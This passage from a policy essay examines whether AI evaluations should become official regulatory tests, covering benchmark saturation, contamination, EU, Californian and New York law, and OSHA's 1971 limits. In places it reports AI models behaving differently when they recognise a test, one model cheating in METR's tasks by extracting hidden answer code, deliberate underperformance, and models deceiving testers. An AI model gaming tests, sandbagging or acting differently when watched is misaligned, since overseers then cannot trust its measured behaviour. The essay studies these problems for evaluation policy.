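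But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

A language model may learn to recognise tests as a by-product of training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. A regulator could not be sure that a model that passed would behave the same way when nothing suggested a test. Punishing developers for cheating would not solve this, because the developer might have done nothing wrong. Keeping the questions secret would help only a little, since the model could still recognise the test from its format. An official test that kept the same published procedure for years would presumably be easier to recognise than a one-off research study.

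### What official status would add

Official status would make a good score more valuable. A high place on a leaderboard already brings publicity and customers. If the law required developers to show that a model was safe enough to release, passing a qualified evaluation could meet part of that requirement. For a model expected to earn $1 billion a year, each month of delay would cost about $83 million in revenue, so a developer could justify spending a great deal to pass the first time.

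A qualified test would probably also stay in use for longer, so developers could spread the cost of preparing for it over more models. Suppose a specialised training set for one test costs $10 million and a developer releases two models a year. The set would serve one model if the test changed every six months, but it could serve ten, at $1 million each, if the test stayed the same for five years. Drug companies value qualified tools for their stability, but a stable AI test would give developers more reason to train specifically for it.

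Every developer would also prepare for the same test. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a common benchmark can steer competitors' investment towards the same capabilities. If the official test left out an important danger, several companies might neglect it at once.

### Whether the added pressure would do harm

Developers already train for public benchmarks. The Arena study and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models both suggest that preparing for a specific test can have large effects even without a legal reward. Official status might therefore make this problem only modestly worse for tests on which developers want high scores.

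That evidence does not cover dangerous-capability evaluations, because the leaderboards in these studies do not reward low scores. A developer that has promised to run such evaluations before releasing a model already has some reason to want a low score. But because it could change its own promise after an inconvenient result and could not change a regulator's pass mark, it would have more reason to try to lower its score under regulation.

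Training for a test can also be useful. A learner who practises emergency stops for a driving test can then stop a car in a real emergency. In the model by Truong and colleagues, training for the test does no harm if the tested tasks represent everything that matters. The question is whether real tests come close enough to meeting that condition.

The benchmark experiments are discouraging, since Spiesberger found that most of the gain did not transfer to similar benchmarks. But training a model to follow rules may transfer better than training it to answer a certain kind of question. The Apollo and OpenAI study is more relevant, and it found large improvements on tests unlike the training, though some of them may have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested. A regulator could test for real improvement with a second evaluation that developers had not prepared for. To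 assess behaviour, it would also need evidence from ordinary use, where the model has fewer signs of being tested.

A regulator could keep test questions secret and punish developers that trained on them, but violations would be difficult to detect. In its standard contamination condition, Xiao and Cheng's method flagged 75% of the models trained on the original test questions. It flagged none of those trained on reworded versions, although freshly written questions did expose the problem. Xiao and Cheng add that a determined company can evade existing detection methods. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that reworded questions can also escape searches of the training data for matching text.

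Unlike leaderboard operators, a regulator could have the power to demand training records, question staff and require a developer to report every version it tested. Evidence from public leaderboards may therefore overstate how much outright cheating would occur on a regulated test.

These powers would be less effective against training on similar tasks. A regulator could ban the use of its own questions, but it could hardly ban developers from teaching models to answer chemistry questions or refuse dangerous requests. The same training examples could both prepare a model for the test and improve it in ordinary use, so an inspector might not be able to tell which the developer intended.

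Keeping the questions secret would also remove some of the convenience that makes qualification attractive. A developer cannot run a test whose questions it is not allowed to see, so it would have to wait for the regulator or an approved laboratory to run it.

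## How fast AI evaluations saturate compared with how fast tools are qualified

A test can saturate because developers train for it or because models get better at what it measures. If this happens within a year or two, a regulator could finish qualifying an AI evaluation just as it stops being useful.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen largely from those that leading AI companies report when they release new models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that models seem able to reach.

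To measure this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by its standard error, which estimates how far chance alone could move the gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is:

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and close to 0 when it is large. For example, the top score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 99.2% and the fifth-best was 98.2%. The researchers estimated the standard error at 3.4 percentage points, so *R* is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

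They count an index of 0.7 or more as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted each benchmark's questions. A longer test leaves less to chance, but they used the square root of the number of questions so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. This treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 questions. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14, although the gap would still not be statistically significant. When they used the full number of questions, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than the overall share.

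The index also leaves out half of the definition, because its limit is the best score so far. LiveBench, which is regularly updated to avoid contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Those models may be stuck at the same level for now, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

The study examined 14 properties that might be related to saturation, including a benchmark's age, its number of questions, how often researchers cite it, its languages, the form of the answers and who wrote the questions. Age and number of questions were the most consistently linked to saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because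 the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks with expert-written questions seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers.

Keeping test items private made no measurable difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. If privacy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from two to one, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The study therefore can't show that keeping items private is useless, though its result is consistent with evidence that developers can raise their scores on private questions by training on similar ones.

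### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, saturated in 14 months even though experts wrote its questions and most were secret. Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch published two as samples and tested models on the other 48.

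The benchmark also started with plenty of room for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) suggests that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology news outlet QbitAI (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

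The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and seven removed problems in Tier 4, which left 43. Two of those are public, so a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

Errors in the original version may have lowered scores, because a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. If the key was wrong for all 19 faulty problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original 50. Epoch's repairs could therefore explain some of the jump from 38% to 97.6%. But even if all 19 answers were wrong, the best model at launch would have solved only about 8% of the sound problems, so most of the improvement since then must have another cause.

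Leaked problems are a possible cause, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 held back. The difference could be chance, but training on the problems OpenAI had would have raised the score on those instead. This result is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but it can't rule out contamination in GPT-6 Astra.

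Epoch could repair the test and declare it saturated without anyone's approval, and it already had a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

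### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, without seeing the automated tests that then check whether the change works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500.

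By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were at fault, so it had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct code unless it used a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes for additional bugs that the description left out.

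That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would have scored about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the practical limit. The 362 problems that OpenAI didn't check may contain flaws too, though probably fewer, because it chose to check problems that its model tended to fail.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

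OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published another audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdraws its recommendation.

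A score of 80.3% means the best model passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The flaws could therefore either raise or lower a score, and adding a fixed number of points would not correct for them.

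No single organisation could retire either benchmark for everyone. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, but could only stop reporting its own scores and urge other developers to do the same. It had even less control over SWE-bench Pro, which came from the data company Scale AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the history of the software projects.

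This arrangement let people abandon a bad test quickly, but it left much of the decision to a company that competes on the test. A developer could use the same freedom to drop a sound benchmark on which its models did poorly. OpenAI published its audit figures and some worked examples, which outsiders can check. The decision affects more than marketing because OpenAI also uses coding results to make deployment and safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

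### METR's 16-hour limit

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had a different problem. Its tasks were too short. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. METR runs each model on many software tasks, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that point lies where METR has little or no data, so a few results can move it a long way.

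In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, on 8 May, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

The estimates had become very uncertain before then. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the benchmark nearly saturated, although she works at METR and considers its tests among the best available. METR was also unsure how long people needed for some tasks. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be from zero to 60%.

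Gaming made the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software set-up. Longer tasks would give such a model more room to show its ability, but evaluators would still have to decide how to score runs in which it cheated.

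METR has since changed its tests. In September METR (2026) used five tasks to assess the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5, focusing on whether it would dramatically speed up AI research. On 20 November it released a new version of its time-horizon measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models could still improve a lot on such a task, but people have to score it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

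### Fourteen months against nineteen

The FDA's review targets for the three stages of qualifying a new drug development tool total 19 months. If a regulator had started such a review on the day each AI test came out, every review would have finished too late.

| AI evaluation | Introduced | End of its usefulness at the frontier | Time between | End of a 19-month review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting it by February 2026 | 18 months | March 2026 |
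| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months | February 2027 |
| METR's enlarged task set | January 2026 | METR posted its 16-hour notice in May 2026 | 3 months | August 2027 |

Repairs to Tier 4 would also have been slow if it had been a qualified tool. Epoch corrected or removed 19 Tier 4 problems in one update. Even the FDA's shorter route for changing a qualified tool has review targets of 16 months, which is longer than Tier 4 took to saturate.

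The table makes qualification look faster than it is, because the 19 months leave out evidence gathering and late reviews. The FDA's seven qualified outcome assessments took about six years on average to qualify.

But an AI regulator wouldn't have to work at the FDA's pace. Drug researchers may need to follow patients for years to learn whether a measure predicts their health, whereas METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to run and check a time-horizon evaluation. Showing that a score predicts real harm would take longer, since few people have used AI to cause the kinds of harm regulators most want to prevent. Still, much of the 19 months is administrative time that a regulator could shorten. The regulator would have had to finish within seven months for Tier 4 to spend even half of its 14 months as a qualified test.

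The three tests in the table also saturated unusually fast. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, 57% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years had not saturated, and some of these might have remained useful after a 19-month review. That figure may be too optimistic, because the study included only benchmarks with reasonably current results and would have missed many that developers had already abandoned.

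Mathematics and coding benchmarks are also poor stand-ins for safety tests because developers compete to score well on them, and a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train models on similar tasks. Dangerous-capability scores might rise more slowly if the danger depends on practical laboratory skill, or if developers deliberately leave the relevant knowledge out of training. Scores on safety-behaviour tests could rise faster, because developers can train directly for the desired answers. The 14-month figure therefore shows how quickly a hard test can saturate, but we can't use it to predict how long a qualified safety test would last.

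### What a saturated test can still show

A regulator often needs to know only whether a model meets a safety threshold, and a test that can no longer rank the best models may still show that.

If a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above four hours, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would have been precise enough to show that the model needed them, because even the lower end was above four hours. With a threshold of 40 hours, the same interval would not have shown whether the model needed them. METR's 16-hour limit creates the same difficulty, because a very high result can support the conclusion that a model has passed a low threshold but can't show that it remains below a much higher one.

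When a model reaches the ceiling of a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer can no longer use a low score to argue that the model is harmless. Yet a model that answers every question in a weapons-related chemistry test may still be unable to help a novice build anything, because the work also takes materials and practical skill. A regulator could reasonably demand precautions until somebody produced a harder test, but harmless models would then face the same restrictions as dangerous ones, because the existing test could not distinguish between them.

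A dangerous-capability test doesn't separate models that all score near zero, but the result can be reassuring. It shows that none of them can do the tasks, provided that the testers gave them suitable tools and no model was hiding its ability.

A safety-behaviour evaluation that every model passes can still serve as a minimum standard, since it would catch a new model that behaved badly on the same questions. But it can't distinguish between the models that pass, even when they differ in ways that matter to the public. Suppose one model behaves unacceptably in one conversation in 1,000 and another in one in 100,000. On a test of 500 questions that resemble ordinary use, the first has a 61% chance of a perfect score and the second a 99.5% chance. Over a million conversations, however, the first would misbehave about 1,000 times and the second about ten.

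A system with a perfect score on 500 such questions could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the regulator would need about 300,000 questions without a failure. Far fewer questions might expose the differences if they were harder, but the regulator would then have to work out how often similar situations arise in ordinary use.

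Developers have a reason to help replace a dangerous-capability test that has reached its ceiling, because a harder test might let them show that their models are harmless and avoid the precautions. But a harder version of a safety-behaviour test that all their models pass could only make those models look worse, so the regulator would probably have to commission it.

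## What happens when an AI measure is written into law

A regulator that has commissioned a harder test still needs the legal power to replace the old one with it. How long the replacement takes depends mainly on where lawmakers or officials wrote the old measure. An agency can rewrite its own guidance at any time, but a number in a statute can stay in force after the government that chose it has left office.

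### Statutes, delegated rules, standards and guidance

Only a legislature can change a statute, and the European Union's AI Act shows how long this can take. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them on 16 and 29 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, and they took effect on 27 July. The process took just over eight months, which is quick for the EU; the original Act took more than three years. Lawmakers had a deadline because some of the duties they wanted to postpone would otherwise have begun in August.

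A legislature can also let a regulator or government department fill in details by delegated rule. In the EU, a statute can let the Commission adopt "delegated acts" on specified matters. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, respond to public comments and be ready to defend the rule in court.

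Committees of experts, many of them employed by companies, agree on technical standards at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. An international standard typically takes about three years to develop. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. But the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, were not ready in time. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly so that the standards could be put in place.

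Guidance is an agency's account of how it reads the law. It does not bind the courts, but companies tend to follow it. For example, the AI Act does not give a computing figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines give one, which Mayer Brown reports as 10<sup>23</sup> training operations, for models that can generate language, images or audio. The Commission can change this figure without asking Parliament.

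| Where the measure stands | Who can change it | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Eight months for the EU's 2026 amendments, often years |
| Delegated rule | A regulator or government department, within limits the legislature sets | Several months at best, years if opponents fight it |
| Technical standard | The standards body, then whoever approves the new version for legal use | About three years for a typical international standard |
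| Guidance | The agency that issued it | As long as the agency needs to write it |

One drawback of rules that can be changed quickly is that they may change after an election rather than after a discovery about testing. In March 2024 the White House budget office told US agencies how to test AI systems that affected people's rights or safety. As Ho and colleagues recount, a new administration replaced that memo in April 2025. The new memo kept the requirement to test systems before deployment, but replaced the two categories of system it had applied to with a single "high-impact" category.

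Lawmakers sometimes replace a binding rule with guidance, which is easier to change. The AI Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance. An AI evaluation qualified the way the FDA qualifies drug development tools would also be fairly flexible, since the agency can rescind a qualification without new legislation. It would lose that flexibility if a legislature copied the test's name and pass mark into a statute.

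### Citing one version or whatever version is current

A law that relies on somebody else's test can cite it in two ways. A dated reference names one version, such as the one published in July 2025. A current reference adopts whatever version is in force when somebody applies the law.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a private organisation, repaired its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, which contained faulty problems. If a law had cited the original version by date, a regulator would have had to keep using the faulty problems until somebody amended the law. If the law had instead cited whichever version was current, the repaired version would have applied the same day, but Epoch AI would then have changed the law by updating its test. A model just above a legal limit could have moved below it, or the reverse, without any public official deciding that it should.

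The main legal objection to current references, which adopt future versions of a standard in advance, is that they hand part of a legislature's lawmaking power to an unelected body that may have no duty to consult the public or give reasons. People also have to be able to find out what the law requires of them. For these reasons, US federal rules allow an agency to incorporate only the approved edition of a publication, without later revisions. Many US state courts have objected to current references in statutes on constitutional grounds. In the EU, a company gets the legal benefit of following a standard only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies draft them.

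The objection is stronger for AI evaluations than for most technical standards. Abdu and Jacobs follow the US standards agency in defining a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised organisation typically approves. Many AI evaluations have not been developed and approved in this way. For example, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it later abandoned. If a law had cited whichever version was current, OpenAI could have revised a test that its competitors were legally obliged to take.

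### The EU's computing threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means they could cause serious harm across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

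A model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold, while a model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would need 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just above it.

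A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, and the European Commission's *Article 52* shows that it can update those criteria by delegated act. A mistake in the threshold is therefore easier to correct for one model than for all of them.

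Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capabilities when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as after improvements in algorithms or hardware efficiency. This is stronger than the FDA's power to rescind a qualification because it describes updating as a duty. But it sets no date, and the Commission decides when an update is necessary. By contrast, the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* requires the Commission to adopt certain delegated acts on overlaps between the AI Act and product safety laws by 2 August 2027.

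The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has the original figure of 10<sup>25</sup>. A delegated act adopted in the autumn might not have taken effect by December because of the time allowed for objections.

The delay has continued even though officials know about the problem. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission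 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a press report of an internal note. By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although dozens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). In July, lawmakers amended other parts of the Act but did not change the threshold.

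One reason for hesitation may be that people who call the threshold outdated disagree on which way to move it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The threshold would then have to rise as developers spend more on training, or it would cover many ordinary models.

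Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell each year to a third of the previous year's level, then after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> operations with about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger would then need a much lower threshold. Experts can estimate both trends, but choosing between the two purposes is a political decision.

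The threshold may also be losing its value as a measure. Erben and colleagues still consider training computation the best proxy available before release for what a model can do, partly because outsiders can check the figure. But they warn that its link with ability has weakened, because developers now improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which doesn't count as training. They also acknowledge that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

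### What the Act and its code require of evaluations

The AI Act refers to benchmarks in several places without naming a specific one. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways to measure accuracy and robustness, but sets no test or pass mark. Benchmarks can also help show that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

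Researchers at the Commission's research centre have warned against relying too heavily on such tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications that criticise AI benchmarks. One recurring complaint is that nobody can trace exactly how, when and by whom a benchmark's data were put together. A company can tolerate that when it uses a benchmark for its own development, but it is a bigger problem for a regulator that wants to base a fine on the score.

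The most detailed requirements are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way for developers to show that they meet their legal duties (Mondaq, *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*). Developers that don't sign it have to show this another way.

The code's safety chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. For each, developers must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art. Testers need enough skill, time and access, and must try to bring out everything the model can do, using tools similar to those a determined misuser might have. They must also consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Developers must often bring in independent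 evaluators too. Acceptable methods include benchmarks, attempts by experts to make the model misbehave, and studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

This approach avoids the worst kind of lock-in. When METR's tasks became too short for the leading models in 2026, a developer that followed the code could not have relied on them indefinitely, and nobody had to amend a law to prevent it. But the approach also creates uncertainty, because two developers can choose different tests for the same risk and each can claim that its own is state of the art.

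People can dispute a test's results as much as the choice of test. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht describes how people read the same finding in opposite ways. If testers instruct a model to pursue a goal at any cost and it then deceives them, those worried about AI see proof of a dangerous ability, while critics of regulation reply that the instruction prompted the deception. Leicht thinks this makes it hard for the two sides to agree on a legal threshold for such behaviour. That difficulty may help explain why lawmakers have preferred to count computing operations, a measure whose meaning is fairly clear.

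### What existing benchmarks leave out

Lawmakers who wanted to name tests would also have found that the best-known ones measure the wrong things. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares popular benchmarks with the code of practice's list of what evaluators should look for. The list has 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine tendencies, such as making up facts or showing discriminatory bias.

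The team selected five benchmarks for their relevance to the list from those that five large developers report in their public documents, then added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand with the capabilities and tendencies each one tested. Three language models labelled the same sample, and the researchers used the one that agreed best with the experts to label the rest. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

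| What a question tests | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Making up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |

A question can count under more than one heading. None of the six benchmarks tested whether AI systems collude or conflict with one another. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the code requires.

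The conclusion is sound, but the study's numbers exaggerate both the coverage and the gaps. Most of the questions about making up facts come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where any wrong answer counts as a made-up fact. MMLU has only about 16,000 questions, but the study counts 115,700, apparently because it includes some 100,000 practice questions distributed with the exam.

The gaps partly reflect which benchmarks the team chose. It left out coding tests, which bear on whether a model can do AI research, and a set of biosecurity questions that, according to its own survey, both OpenAI and Anthropic use. The agreement scores also can't show that the labelling model recognises rare topics. If 31 of 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the experts probably labelled none. Still, the researchers are probably right that a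 collection of exam questions contains few tests of whether a model can escape supervision.

If the EU had written the most widely reported benchmarks into the Act, it would have given legal force to many questions about general knowledge and almost none about the dangers the code covers. The regulator would have had to add the missing subjects one amendment at a time, while developers could have cited excellent official scores.

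### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a computing threshold but doesn't specify any tests. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. They choose the tests and the thresholds for danger, and can change them, but must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

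Under the California law, a developer can replace a saturated test within weeks, but only the legislature can change the computing and revenue figures, because they are in the statute. From 2027, though, a state department must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definitions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and it now uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets them choose their evaluations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and can make rules for carrying out the law. That kind of power doesn't normally let an agency change a number in a statutory definition, so changing the thresholds would probably take another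 statute.

Neither state has an official test, so neither risks locking in a bad one. This also lets a developer pick an evaluation on which its model looks harmless. The public can read the framework and criticise the choice, but using a weak test does not automatically break the law.

The computing figures are easier to lock in, and agreement between jurisdictions could make them even harder to change. If two states share a definition, a developer needs to make only one calculation, but if either legislature changes its number, the definitions no longer match. Each state then has a reason to wait for the other to change its number, much as drug companies wait for a competitor to try a new endpoint first.

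### The exposure limits of 1971

American workplace safety law shows how long an official number can stay in force after experts have abandoned it. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 and, for two years, let it adopt existing standards without the usual hearings. In 1971 OSHA used this shortcut to set several hundred limits on chemicals in workplace air. Most came from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968.

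The association kept revising its list every year, but OSHA's limits did not change, because the agency had in effect made a dated reference. It could update them only through its ordinary procedure, which required evidence and public comment and very often involved a lawsuit.

In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule covering 428 substances, which tightened 212 existing limits and introduced 164 new ones. Industry groups sued over limits they thought too strict, and unions sued over limits they thought too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*. The court accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances in one proceeding, but it found that the agency had not shown, as required for each substance, that the old limit left workers at significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new one.

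The 1971 limits came back into force, and most still apply, though OSHA has since replaced a few, including those for silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017. For carbon monoxide, the legal limit is 50 parts per million averaged over a working day. The 1989 rule would have reduced it to 35, and the hygienists' association now recommends 25. OSHA acknowledges that many of its limits are outdated and don't protect workers adequately. Congress's audit office found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to produce a standard.

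OSHA's trouble began because it could adopt exposure limits through a quick procedure but could remove them only through a slow one. An AI law could repeat this by letting a regulator adopt popular benchmarks immediately but requiring full proof, test by test, before it replaced any of them. Carbon monoxide is as poisonous now as it was in 1971, but a change in the models alone can make an AI test outdated, so the consequences might be worse.

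The comparison is limited because a chemical exposure limit directly restricts what an employer may do, and the court was protecting employers from costs that OSHA had not justified. A regulator that replaced one evaluation with another of similar difficulty might need less evidence, but it should still expect a challenge from any developer whose model passed the old test and failed the new one.

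### The case for fixed legal measures

A threshold that is hard to change also protects the developers who have to comply with it. A developer planning a large training run needs to know beforehand which duties will apply, and it can find out by comparing the computing power it expects to use with a fixed threshold. If a regulator could replace a test at any time, the developer might prepare for one set of requirements and face another when the model was ready.

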